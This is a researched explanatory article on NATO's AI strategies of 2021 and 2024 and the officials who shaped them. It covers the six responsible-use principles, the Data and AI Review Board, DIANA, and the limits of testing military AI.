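# NATO's assistant secretaries general and the AI strategies of 2021 and 2024

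## The office and the first work on AI under Antonio Missiroli, 2017 to 2020

NATO, the defence alliance of 32 North American and European states, adopted its first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2021 and a revised version in July 2024. The member states, which NATO calls Allies, agreed on both texts by consensus. The International Staff prepares such texts. It consists of roughly 1,000 civilians at NATO headquarters in Brussels, who advise the Allies and carry out their decisions. An assistant secretary general heads each of the staff's divisions, one of which has been responsible for new technologies.

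Three people have held that post since NATO took up AI. Antonio Missiroli, an Italian historian and former think-tank director, served from 2017 to October 2020. David van Weel, a former Dutch naval officer who had advised the Dutch prime minister, served from late 2020 to mid-2024, during the period of the first strategy. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe took over in September 2024, but by March 2026 NATO's *International Staff officials* (2026) listed him as head of cyber and digital transformation, with innovation in another division.

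AI was not among the subjects NATO named when it set up the Emerging Security Challenges Division in August 2010, which were terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber defence and energy security. By March 2024, NATO's overview *International Staff* (2024) also listed AI, climate and hybrid threats (mixtures of military and non-military pressure, such as sabotage combined with disinformation). The head of the division is the Secretary General's main adviser on all these subjects, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's profile *David van Weel*. AI is therefore one of several subjects that share the head's attention, and under Missiroli it got much less than cyberattacks and terrorism.

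The post matters for military AI because of interoperability, the ability of different Allies' forces and systems to work together. *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence* (Christie, 2022) explains why software makes this harder. A large platform such as a warship takes years to build, which gives governments time to buy the same model or agree on common requirements. A small team can write an algorithm for one military problem in weeks, and a team in another country may solve the same problem quite differently unless both work to tight standards. Yet formal coordination slows the rapid revision that good software depends on. Christie, who was a NATO official until 2020, thought this problem could be solved. But someone has to propose common standards, and at NATO that person usually works for the International Staff.

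### How a NATO strategy comes about

NATO's member governments make decisions by consulting until they have a text that all of them can accept, without a vote. This rule applies in every committee and in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body (NATO, 2023). Michel (2024) described how the process works in practice in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The Secretary General, the International Staff or any Ally may put forward a proposal, but the staff take the lead. They sound out objections in committees, most of which a staff member chairs, while the national delegations talk to one another and to their capitals. Most of the deciding is done before a paper reaches the Council. Ministers or heads of government then adopt the more important texts.

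When a delegate cannot commit their government on the spot, the chair may circulate the text under a "silence procedure", which means it counts as approved unless an Ally objects in writing before a deadline. An objection normally sends the text back to committee. By tradition, NATO does not disclose who objected.

Governments find it easier to stay silent than to vote yes. Michel gives the example of the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, which the Greek government did not block although polls showed that 95 percent of Greeks opposed it. Greece then kept its own forces out of the combat missions. Likewise, an Ally's assent to an AI strategy may mean only that it saw no reason to block the text.

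An assistant secretary general can push a subject up the agenda, oversee the first draft, look for compromises and explain the result in public, but cannot make the decision. Michel stressed that neither the Secretary General nor any other official can overrule an Ally. This makes it hard to credit an official with a NATO text, since the public sees only the agreed version and not the bargaining that produced it.

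The division also shared work on AI with other parts of NATO. Mircea Geoană, then Deputy Secretary General, chaired the Innovation Board, where NATO's senior leaders coordinated work on new technologies and tried to remove obstacles. In a speech on AI that NATO published, Geoană said that work on big data, AI and robotics was led by Allied Command Transformation, the strategic command in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares NATO's forces for future warfare. In October 2018, NATO sent Geoană's predecessor, Rose Gottemoeller, to speak at a forum session on military uses of AI. NATO's top leaders and the military command were thus both more visible on AI than the assistant secretary general.

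### Missiroli's route to NATO

Missiroli came from European Union policy research. NATO's official biography, *Antonio Missiroli* (2018), lists a doctorate in contemporary history from the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and later research posts in Rome, Oxford and Paris. He was director of studies at the European Policy Centre in Brussels from 2005 to 2010, then an adviser in the European Commission's policy bureau. From 2012 to 2017 he directed the EU Institute for Security Studies in Paris, the Union's think tank on foreign and defence policy. None of this work was technical, and he did not claim otherwise. He introduced himself at a 2019 conference on nuclear security as "a boring historian and a superficial political scientist".

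Antonio Missiroli joined NATO in December 2017. According to the NATO Defense College, he left on 31 October 2020, a year before the alliance's first AI strategy.

### Activity without a policy

For most of Missiroli's term, NATO had projects involving AI but no common position on it. Hill (2020), who had been NATO's legal adviser until February of that year, said so in April in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. Discussion among the Allies was in its "early phases". Allied Command Transformation had held two informal workshops for ambassadors and military representatives, in March 2018 and October 2019. One idea from the 2018 workshop was that Allies might want to discuss the legal side of AI at NATO. In a disaster-relief exercise in Serbia in October 2018, software had sorted aerial images to find victims faster. Staff were also working on a data-sharing policy.

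Officials talked mostly about using AI to sift surveillance data and defend computer networks, and less about autonomous weapons. Hill thought this was partly because Allies were reluctant to repeat in Brussels a debate that states were already having in Geneva under a United Nations convention, but mainly because the technology of the day was better suited to more routine uses.

Hill saw two difficulties for any common policy. First, several Allies had begun writing their own principles. France had three, on international law, human control and the responsibility of commanders, and the US Department of Defense adopted five in February 2020. The principles shared some terms, but it was unclear whether the governments would agree on how to apply them to a particular system. Second, if AI sped up military action, some Allies might see it as a way around consensus and the Council's political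 control, and turn against the technology.

At a conference in November 2019, participants noted that NATO still had no military AI strategy and that the American one did not mention NATO. Missiroli's former institute summarised the conference in *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence*.

### The innovation unit, the roadmap and the advisory group

Of three developments in 2019 and 2020 that prepared the ground for a strategy, the closest to Missiroli was the Innovation Unit, which dates from 2019. Christie wrote that it and a Data Policy Unit from the same year were part of the Emerging Security Challenges Division, which Missiroli managed, but did not say whose idea the Innovation Unit was. Its head, Rob Murray, told Swinscow-Hall in *White City a blueprint for security innovation says NATO Head of Innovation* that the team was there to create conditions in which innovation could flourish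 across 30 countries, and focused less on single projects such as using AI to predict aircraft maintenance. For example, it was working on a standard for vetting investors, because defence start-ups had taken money that later turned out to come from hostile states. Murray said that even getting the team's vision accepted took a lot of negotiation.

The unit did produce work on AI. According to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Edward Hunter Christie* (2021), Christie, its deputy head, was the lead author of NATO's 2020 policy white papers on AI and on autonomous technologies. He then returned as lead consultant for the 2021 strategy. Both details come from a short biographical note that may be Christie's own description of his role. He is still the clearest personal link between the work of Missiroli's term and the later strategy, though he ranked two levels below Missiroli.

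The Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Roadmap is named after NATO's term for new technologies it expects to change defence. By June 2019, Allied Command Transformation was describing the roadmap, in a passage Hill quoted, as a plan for quick demonstrations under realistic conditions to show NATO the opportunities and threats each technology presented. Defence ministers approved the roadmap that October. NATO's brochure *NATO: Ready for the Future* said the roadmap would let Allies consider what the technologies meant for deterrence, military capabilities, legal and ethical norms, and arms control.

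Ministers approved the roadmap before the leaders met in London in December 2019, though some accounts, including the Council on Geostrategy's *Emerging disruptive technologies*, trace it to that meeting. According to NATO (2021), the leaders agreed in London to concentrate on seven fields: AI, data, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic systems and space. Their public declaration was less specific, promising to keep the alliance's technological edge "while preserving our values and norms". Hill took this phrase as a sign that law and ethics would have a place in the work, though the leaders had not said which values or norms they meant. None of these accounts mentions Missiroli, and Hill connected only one part of NATO, Allied Command Transformation, with the roadmap.

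Of this early work, the outside advisory group is the least closely linked to Missiroli. NATO announced the group in July 2020, with 12 members from universities and industry, and its formal title identified it as the Secretary General's group. On 28 September it met the Innovation Board for the first time and presented recommendations. According to NATO (2020), the experts focused on data and quantum technology, suggested that NATO rethink how it deals with companies outside the defence industry, and stressed the need for strong ethical principles. Geoană spoke for NATO at the meeting. The International Staff was to act on the recommendations, but Missiroli had only a month left in office, so most of that work fell to his successor.

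### What Missiroli argued about AI, deterrence and arms control

While he held the post, Missiroli said little about AI in public and spoke instead about cyberattacks and hybrid threats. His November 2019 interview with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, for instance, was about NATO's role in cyberspace. But two texts from his time in office and one from shortly afterwards show how he thought about weapons made of software.

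The earliest is his autumn 2019 talk to the nuclear security conference, given in a personal capacity. Missiroli argued that the methods of nuclear and chemical arms control would not work against cyber weapons. No international agency monitors code as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. Inspectors cannot reliably find or destroy a weapon that may be a laptop or a piece of code, and its owner can easily make another. Many of the people who use such weapons are beyond the control of any state. The damage is also hard to see, so it does not cause the horror that turned opinion against nuclear weapons. He concluded that since governments cannot limit the weapons, they should try to restrict what the weapons are used against.

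He was equally doubtful about deterrence. An attacker in cyberspace can strike anywhere at any time and deny it afterwards, which rules out the kind of absolute deterrence that nuclear weapons had provided since 1945. Societies would also need resilience, and he stressed educating the public. He mentioned AI only briefly, as part of the next wave of technology, noting its promise for medicine, the public fear of "killer robots", and rising powers that did not feel bound by the same moral rules.

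Missiroli discussed AI more fully in an article in the magazine *NATO Review* on 5 May 2020 (NATO, 2020). It began with a change in where weapons come from. Armies once paid for inventions such as radar and the jet engine, which civilians later used. Digital products now reach millions of consumers first, and states, militias and terrorists then adapt them.

He took a middle position on autonomous weapons. He argued that autonomy was a matter of degree and that automatic weapons such as landmines had long existed. An unmanned aircraft needs some autonomy to remain useful once an enemy interferes with it. But he thought the danger of miscalculation and escalation, and the lack of anyone to hold accountable, favoured "meaningful human control". He was not confident that this would settle the matter, because a state with a temporary lead might be tempted to strike first, and some states would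 not play by the same rules. Talks at the United Nations had stalled partly because countries developing such weapons saw no advantage in regulating them. He also pointed out that AI could help arms control by recognising patterns in the data inspectors use to verify agreements.

He wrote that past efforts to control military technologies had been based on concerns about ethics, legality, stability or safety, and that military AI raised all four. International norms had mostly come after a technology matured, often with experts pressing for them. He was somewhat encouraged by the codes of conduct that companies, the Pentagon and members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had begun to support. The best outcome he could imagine was that the most powerful states would refrain from using AI weapons against each other, as they do with poison gas and anti-satellite weapons.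 This fits his scepticism about inspections, since restraint in use does not require anyone to count or destroy code. He gave NATO no role in this part of the argument.

Five months after leaving, he reused long passages of the article in a policy brief for the Brussels School of Governance, *High Tech, Low Take* (Missiroli, 2021). He replaced the comparison with poison gas with a warning about an "unrestrained arms race" in AI and related technologies, with no international community of experts pushing for binding rules as there had been for weapons of mass destruction. He was also franker about the alliance. The Innovation Board was to propose a fresh strategy for new technologies, but he wrote that the 30 Allies had "no clear agreement on what to do collectively", least of all on funding and procurement, and that their capabilities were too unequal to make a shared approach easy. He advised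 NATO and the EU to pick a few priorities and fund them properly, with NATO concentrating on common standards and interoperability and the EU on regulation.

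## David van Weel and the 2021 AI strategy

David van Weel succeeded Missiroli in November 2020. Unlike Missiroli, who had come from research, he came from the Dutch government. He trained as a naval officer, served on several frigates and moved to the defence ministry in 2004, according to *CV David van Weel* (2024), published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament. There he worked on the Dutch mission in Afghanistan and was secretary to the ministerial committee on replacing the F-16 fighter. From 2014 he ran the ministry's policy on NATO, the EU and military operations, and from 2016 he advised the prime minister on foreign policy and defence. None of these jobs was specifically about AI, but he had learned from them how a national government decides what it can accept, which was useful because the 2021 AI strategy needed the consent of 30 governments.

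### The drafting, February to October 2021

Defence ministers endorsed "Foster and Protect", a general strategy for emerging and disruptive technologies, in February 2021. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, its goals were for allies to develop and adopt technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to guard against hostile use of such technologies and interference with their own. Van Weel had been in office for about three months, so the staff had probably begun this work under Missiroli.

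In an interview on 4 March, published by C4ISRNET (2021), van Weel promised the AI strategy by the summer. NATO would eventually write a strategy for each of the seven fields in its 2019 roadmap, but AI and data came first. His main concern was interoperability, or how to "keep all allies on the same hymn sheet" as they bought unfamiliar technology. He expected the strategy to cover technical standards, principles of responsible use and export controls, after which NATO and the Allies could start writing AI into their military requirements. The same month, he told Politico that Allies would also get a platform for testing their AI against NATO standards, according to a later VentureBeat report.

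Van Weel also told Politico that new technology passed easily from Chinese companies to the Chinese military, and he doubted that China was having the same debates about responsible use. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Building the AI International Accord* reprinted his remarks.

By April the staff were preparing questions for the member states, which van Weel described at an online event of the Estonian defence ministry covered by C4ISRNET. The questions included whether a system fell within NATO's legal mandate, whether it was free of bias, and whether the manufacturer or the operator was responsible if an autonomous vehicle had an accident. They also included whether the operator could explain what the vehicle was doing and turn it off if it did something unexpected. Van Weel wanted the level of scrutiny to depend on a system's purpose and rise with its autonomy, so that an algorithm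 sorting office data in Brussels would face lighter checks than an autonomous weapon. Companies would get a list of quantifiable principles and could work out which ones their products met.

NATO missed the summer target. When its leaders met in Brussels on 14 June, they launched an accelerator for start-ups and agreed to set up an investment fund, but had no AI strategy to adopt. Their communiqué mentioned "principles of responsible use" without listing any. On 13 July, NATO was still "finalizing" the text. On 21 October, defence ministers agreed to the strategy and to NATO's first policy on using data, as NATO (2021) announced the next day.

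NATO gave no public reason for the delay, which was short for a text that 30 governments had to accept. One possible cause is disagreement over weapons. VentureBeat pointed out that the United States, France and Britain had developed autonomous weapons technology, while Belgium and Germany had voiced concerns about it. But nothing published shows that this disagreement delayed the strategy.

Four days after the adoption, the magazine *NATO Review* published an article by Zoe Stanley-Lockman and Edward Hunter Christie explaining the strategy. Christie, the strategy's lead consultant, was by then no longer a NATO official.

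### What the Allies agreed

NATO has published only a summary of the strategy. Van Weel told an American audience in December 2021 that even this was unusual, saying, "We try to keep secrets a lot." The full text evidently contains more than the summary, because NATO's 2024 revision includes an "updated list of Outcomes" and the 2021 summary has no such list.

NATO set four aims in the summary. The Allies would lead by example in using AI responsibly. They would adopt AI faster, in ways that let their forces work together. They would protect their own AI and their ability to innovate, which included putting the principles into practice. Finally, they would identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and others.

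AI was to be used at three levels, which Berger's *The Alliance in the loop* distinguishes by how much harm a failure would do. A fault in enterprise software, such as a payroll system, endangers few people, while a fault in operational software, such as the controls of an unmanned vehicle, can kill. Mission support, which includes logistics and intelligence analysis, falls between the two. The public principles do not use this scale and apply "across all types of AI applications". Van Weel's idea that scrutiny should rise with autonomy is therefore reflected only in flexible words such as "appropriate".

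NATO called the principles a "baseline" for Allies and noted that some already had their own. The principles give Allies without such rules a minimum to start from. They do not change existing national or international obligations, so Allies with stricter rules can keep them. The summary contains no penalty for Allies that fall short of the principles.

The summary does not mention autonomous weapons. A year later, in its plan for autonomous systems, NATO referred the matter to guiding principles that states had endorsed in 2019 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and so kept the dispute within the convention's talks in Geneva.

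### The six principles, applied to drone images

A fairly ordinary military use of AI shows what the principles would require. Suppose an Ally's army buys software that flags military vehicles in images from a reconnaissance drone, and an analyst decides whether to report them to a commander. The US military had such uses in mind for its own principles, according to the Associated Press article *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

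The principle of lawfulness commits Allies to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law, "as applicable". The qualifier is there because Allies have not all joined the same treaties and disagree about how far human rights law applies on a battlefield. Before the army bought the software, its lawyers would have to ask whether an analyst who relies on the flags can still tell military vehicles from civilian ones, as the law of war requires, and they would put their answer in writing.

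The principle of responsibility and accountability requires people to apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and requires "clear human responsibility". The army would therefore decide in advance who may act on a flag, and would log who confirmed each flag and how long they looked at the image. Without the log, the developer, the analyst and the commander could each blame the others after a strike on a farmer's truck. The principle does not specify what each of them is responsible for, so it does not settle van Weel's April question about manufacturers and operators.

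The strategy combines explainability and traceability in a single principle, although they are different tasks. AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO, the Ally or both. To trace a flag, the army needs the original image, the software version, the confidence score and a record of the training images, all of which any competent engineer can store. Explaining why the software took a particular shape for a tank is much harder, because image-recognition networks do not produce reasons that a person can read. An Ally with good records but poor explanations could plausibly say that its system was "appropriately" understandable.

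Reliability is the most concrete of the six. Each application needs an "explicit, well-defined" use case, and the Ally must test its safety, security and robustness within that use case for as long as it is in service. For the drone software, the use case might be trucks and armoured vehicles on open ground, in daylight, from a certain height. An army that had tested the software over summer fields would have to test it again before using it over snow. It would also have to test the software against decoys and camouflage, because an enemy will certainly use them.

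The principle contains no acceptable error rate. Van Weel's quantifiable principles would have needed numbers of this kind, but the public text has none. Without them, Allies may disagree about software that sounds accurate. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images show a military vehicle, software might find 95 of them and wrongly flag only 2 percent of the other 9,900 images. The analyst would then receive 293 flags, of which 198, or about two-thirds, would be false. One Ally might accept this because a person checks every flag, while another might refuse it. If the two then shared flags during a joint operation, they would have the interoperability problem that van Weel wanted the strategy to prevent.

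Under the governability principle, allies must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to take steps such as switching a system off. The army would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the number of flags or in the share that analysts reject. It would need a switch that turns off the flags but leaves the drone's pictures on the screen, and analysts who still know how to search those pictures unaided. If the flags went straight to another system, such as one that aims artillery, the switch would also have to cut that link and recall flags already sent. The principle also calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction", a phrase that is open to interpretation.

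The last principle, bias mitigation, calls for "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and in data. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO gives gender and ethnicity as examples, but bias can also affect software that identifies vehicles. If the training pictures from one region show pickup trucks mostly in the hands of fighters, the software will tend to flag farmers' pickups there. The army could detect this by comparing false alarms across regions and vehicle types. Taking such steps would meet its commitment even if some of the bias remained.

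### The American wording

Much of this text came from the five American AI principles of February 2020. *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the US Department of Defense's AI office, set out these principles in full. American personnel were to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", and AI was to have "explicit, well-defined uses" that the department would test throughout the AI's life. NATO repeated both phrases almost word for word. The American principle on governable AI likewise includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

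The differences between NATO's principles and the American list are smaller but not trivial. NATO made lawfulness a separate principle. The American list has no principle on law, though JAIC presented all five of its principles as helping to meet existing legal commitments. NATO also added certification and verification, by NATO or the Allies, and the phrase about human-machine interaction. The American text is stricter on traceability. It requires that "relevant personnel" understand the technology and that methods be "auditable", with documentation of the design. NATO did not specify who must understand the system, and it dropped both "auditable" and "documentation".

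The resemblance is not surprising, because few Allies had finished national texts to draw on. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, called the US Department of Defense the leader in this field. France had also set out its views, but Britain and Canada were still forming theirs, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. The American text was therefore the obvious starting point, and using it meant that the largest Ally did not have to accept anything new. Christie wrote that the principles built on "emerging national commitments", which fits this account.

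This limits how much of the wording anyone can credit to van Weel. The summary includes the common principles, concern for interoperability and role for test centres that he had asked for in public that spring. It does not include the graded scrutiny, measurable thresholds or export controls he had also asked for, though some of these may be in the part that NATO kept secret.

### Sauer's objection

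Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, said that regulators spent too much effort dividing autonomy into categories and matching each category to possible uses. He advised them to assume that the machine could do everything, and then to ask, "what role are humans supposed to play?" His comments appeared in C4ISRNET's April report, before the strategy was finished.

Half of this criticism does not apply to the summary, which does not define autonomy and covers all AI alike. But the summary does not answer his question either. The principle of governability comes closest, but an army could satisfy it while leaving people very little to do. If the drone software sent an analyst a flag every three seconds and the analyst approved nearly all of them, the system would be doing what its designers intended, anyone could turn it off, and the army could say who approved each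 flag. Yet nobody would really have judged whether each flagged vehicle was a target. An off switch lets people stop a system once they have noticed a fault, whereas Sauer wanted officials to decide beforehand which judgments a person must make.

Still, his approach would have been harder to agree on, because thirty governments would have had to name the decisions that machines may never take. Some governments were developing autonomous weapons, while others were uneasy about such weapons altogether. Both camps could accept the phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction", but Allies would then face Sauer's question again each time two of them had to operate a system together.

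### Van Weel's case for military AI

Van Weel defended the strategy on 7 December 2021 in an online discussion at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said he often heard on panels that people did not trust the military with AI. He thought keeping AI out of defence was as unrealistic as reserving the steam engine for commerce or refusing to supply the army with electricity. He said governments had come "late to the party", regulating AI after it had been widely used and misused, and needed to understand new technologies earlier.

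The comparison works for AI as a whole, which is as useful for maintenance and translation as for weapons. It is little help in judging any particular use, because states have accepted engines and electricity in their armies and still banned some of the weapons that industry made possible. Van Weel had set aside what he called "the killer robot discussion" before he made the comparison.

His second argument was that swarms of AI-guided drones might attack a city or its water supply, and that the Allies could not stop them without AI. He therefore warned governments not to "over-regulate" before they knew that they could defend themselves within their own rules. This argument is stronger, since a person can't pick out and track hundreds of drones in the few minutes available. But swarm defence is also the hardest case for the principles, because a system fast enough to work leaves no time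 for someone to approve each shot. The operator would instead have to choose the area, the hours and the kinds of target in advance, and the strategy's public text has no guidance on this. The need to shoot down drones also doesn't justify the same speed in attacks on people.

On trust, van Weel said that "principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable" and that developers had to build them in from the first idea to delivery. He proposed test centres alongside universities, where Allies developing AI together could check it against common protocols and standards. He hoped that if 30 democracies held industry to such standards, the rest of the world might eventually follow. NATO did not yet have these standards in December 2021. A Data and AI Review Board took on the task of developing them from October 2022.

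### DIANA and the Innovation Fund

The test centres were to belong to DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which the leaders had launched in June. DIANA selects companies by competition, gives them access to test sites and military users, and teaches them how defence ministries buy. The Allies also created the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund that invests in start-ups over 15 years.

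Van Weel's role in DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund is clearer than his role in the six principles. Christie wrote that the division's Innovation Unit developed both projects, and the Eerste Kamer's document lists their founding among his responsibilities. He also served as DIANA's interim managing director in 2022 and 2023. The ideas were not all his, since NATO's outside advisory group had recommended a research agency and an investment bank with its own venture fund in March 2021. Van Weel called these "bold ideas" but said NATO had to consider its existing structures and the wishes of 30 members. All Allies take part in DIANA, but each could choose whether to pay into the fund, so a reluctant government had no need to block it. Seventeen Allies had signed up to the fund by October 2021, and 24 belonged by March 2024.

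DIANA grew quickly. In November 2023 it selected its first 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants. In March 2024 it expanded its network from 90 test centres to 182, in 28 countries. It was still expanding in 2026. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network* that DIANA's board approved a budget that included five new centres in Romania. In October it signed an agreement with Ukraine to develop and test technologies together, according to NATO (2026).

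Despite this growth, the centres might not do what van Weel described in December 2021. NATO's November 2026 overview presented DIANA as an agency that runs competitions for innovators, and the test centres as a way to help them develop their products. It did not mention checks against the six principles, and it named the Data and AI Review Board as the body that deals with responsible use.

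## Putting the principles into practice and revising the strategy, 2022 to July 2024

The 2021 principles did not specify what a team building an AI system had to do to satisfy them. On 13 October 2022, defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board to work this out. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to write a "user-friendly" certification standard for new AI and data projects. Van Weel headed the division at the time and left eight days before NATO published its revised AI strategy in July 2024.

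### What the Review Board can do

NATO gave the Board three aims: to build trust among the public, companies and the people who would use military AI, to turn the principles into standards and good practice, and to give Allies a place to exchange experience. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society and may be an expert in anything from computer science to philosophy. When the Board first met, on 7 February 2023, its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists, according to NATO (2023). Finland and Sweden, which were waiting to join the alliance, also had representatives.

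Whether the Board's work is binding depends on who owns the AI. People in charge of AI projects in NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies (the "NATO Enterprise") must periodically assess their own work against the principles. These bodies were also to comply with the certification standard once the Board had issued it. Allies can choose whether to use the Board's tools in their national forces. The Board therefore has most influence over NATO's own software, which in 2022 meant trials in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis, and least over armed systems, almost all of which belong to Allies.

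The Board's published terms do not give it the power to stop a project, even one of NATO's own. They do not mention outside audits or penalties, and they include a warning against creating "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, told a London conference that the Board set limits as well as giving guidance and helping Allies exchange information, according to Anadolu's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. But he gave no example of a limit, and under the published terms any limit could only be advisory.

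The Board shares this weakness with NATO as a whole. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, concluded from documents and interviews with senior NATO officials that the organisation has neither the capacity nor the mandate to enforce its technology standards. The success of its AI policy depends entirely on national authorities. They also explained that NATO might want public principles it cannot enforce because many software developers and robotics companies dislike military work, and published principles can reassure an engineer who is unsure about working with NATO. In October 2022, the month ministers agreed to create the Board, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their products, which prompted NATO officials to think about their reputation with such companies. Published principles can also backfire, since an Ally that openly ignored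 them would damage the credibility of the whole alliance.

### Applying the principles to autonomous systems

At the same October meeting, ministers approved NATO's first plan for autonomous systems. NATO applied its six existing principles to every autonomous system that uses AI instead of writing new ones. The Board was to help work out what the principles require in practice. For lethal autonomous weapons, the plan also follows the Geneva principles, under which the law of war applies in full.

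Read literally, the plan applies the six principles only to systems that use AI. That excludes some machines that act on their own, such as landmines and guns that follow a simple rule to fire at anything approaching above a certain speed. Yet soldiers need to be able to switch off an automatic gun whatever software it contains.

Suppose the army's reconnaissance drone now flies itself and chooses where to look. Under the reliability principle, the army would have to test the navigation and the search pattern as well as the software that flags vehicles. Governability would also be harder to achieve, because an off switch at headquarters is useless once an enemy jams the radio link. The designers must therefore decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact returns, lands or carries on. The published summary of the plan does not specify which behaviour would satisfy the governability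 principle.

Two of the plan's desired outcomes show how early this work was. One is that Allies should have a "shared understanding and characterisation" of autonomous systems, which they evidently lacked in 2022. The other is that they should be able to manage different levels of autonomy when their systems operate together. This comes close to van Weel's 2021 idea that scrutiny should rise with autonomy, but the summary does not specify checks for any level.

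### The certification standard

The Board began writing the standard at its first meeting and was due to finish it by the end of 2023. NATO wanted "concrete checks and balances" that both companies and public institutions could use, especially for governability, traceability and reliability.

NATO had decided that the standard would be a process standard, which covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. For the drone software, such a standard might require the army to record where its training images came from, test in the conditions it expects and name the person who approves each new version. It would not normally set a maximum share of false flags, so Allies could still disagree about the same software, but each would know how the others had tested it.

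On 28 November 2023, van Weel still expected the standard by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). There is no public sign that the Board met this deadline or has finished the standard since. In May 2024, Mimi Nguyen, an adviser on data and AI in van Weel's division, listed NATO's technology milestones in a presentation, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). The list included the creation of the Board but no standard, though this is weak evidence because nearly everything on the list was a strategy or a plan. In July, the revised strategy still listed developing best practices for certification as a future task. NATO's own timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, shows that the work started in February 2023 but doesn't show that it was completed.

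Herzog and Kunertova, however, wrote in spring 2024 that a "NATO Responsible AI User certification" now backed the strategy. They did not describe it or name anyone who held it, and elsewhere in the article they wrote only that NATO had set up the Board to begin work on a certification standard. They may have mistaken a planned certification for a finished one. NATO has not named any company, Ally or project that uses the standard.

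NATO gave no reason for the delay. The technology was changing quickly, and ChatGPT had appeared between the ministers' decision and the Board's first meeting. NATO was also short of expertise. Herzog and Kunertova reported that work on the 2021 technology strategy had involved about a quarter of NATO's personnel, many of whom were learning on the job, and had taken experts away from other parts of the organisation.

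### "100% of the cases"

While the Board was working on the standard, van Weel described reliability in much stronger terms than the Allies had agreed. He told Ukrinform in an interview published on 30 May 2023 (*Ukrainians apply new ideas and innovations on the battlefield*) that NATO had to know "in 100% of the cases" how an AI system would behave, above all when lives were at stake. He called the principles the Allies' "minimum demands" of AI and hoped they would become the world standard.

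The written principle asks only for testing within defined uses. An application could pass every test and still sometimes do something that nobody expected.

No amount of testing could provide the certainty van Weel asked for. In an ordinary program, an engineer can read the rule that shuts down an engine above a certain temperature and know what will happen at every temperature. Image-recognition software instead uses millions of numbers, which are adjusted during training until it gives the right answers for the training images. It will normally give the same answer each time for the same image, but an engineer generally has to run it to find out what it will do with a new one. Nguyen's presentation a year later listed "still a black box" among the main problems of AI in defence.

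Testers can therefore try only a sample of the images the software might have to process, so they can only estimate its error rate. Suppose the software makes no mistakes on *n* test images, chosen at random from the conditions in which the army will use it. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out error rates that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest remaining rate, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 images without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or an average of 10 mistakes per 10,000 images. Testing 30,000 images without a mistake would lower this limit to one mistake per 10,000, but no number of tests would lower it to zero.

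Even this estimate holds only while the battlefield resembles the test images. Nobody can predict every failure before use, so *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* proposes reporting and analysing failures after deployment and using the results to decide how to deploy the system next. This fits the principle's requirement for testing throughout a system's life, but some first accidents may still be unavoidable, and if the system is a weapon, someone may die before the army learns of the fault.

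An army can come closer to meeting van Weel's standard by using the ordinary software around the network. For example, it can write a fixed rule that no flag reaches the artillery until an analyst has confirmed it, and engineers can check that rule thoroughly. They would then know the limits of what the system can do, though not what it will flag. Van Weel may have meant something like this, but he did not say so.

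### From principles to usable guidance

Researchers found in 2025 that people building and using military AI still lacked instructions they could follow to apply the principles. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argued that NATO's principles mean different things in different operations, and that people apply them inconsistently without clear guidance. Both lead data science work at the Dutch defence ministry, where colleagues have to use the principles, and Meerveld is an air force officer.

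They compared transparency at sea and in space. An underwater drone looking for mines gets noisy sonar signals and may have to react at once, so its operator needs to see immediately how confident the software is. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, and its operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can review the calculation in detail before acting. Requiring a full review in both cases would be useless for the drone, and providing only a confidence score would give the satellite's operators less information than they have time to review.

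To sort such cases, Meerveld and Lindelauf distinguished five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation (attack and defence, each with or without physical force, plus support) and three levels of conflict (peace, the "grey zone" short of war, and high-intensity war). These combine into 75 contexts. Officers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists would discuss what the principles require in a given context and record the answers in a shared database. A second database would record failures of military AI, as aviation authorities record air accidents, so that armies could learn from each other's mistakes. The journal article *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025) sets out the classification more fully.

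The classification helps to find questions but not to answer them, because two systems in the same context can carry very different risks. Software that flags vehicles for an analyst and a program that schedules repairs to the drone could both count as support for air operations in a high-intensity war. Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledged that many missions cross the boundaries between contexts. Guidance for all 75 would also be a lot of work for a Board that had apparently not finished one general standard. The failure database looks easier to start, though armies would have to tell one another about mistakes they usually keep secret.

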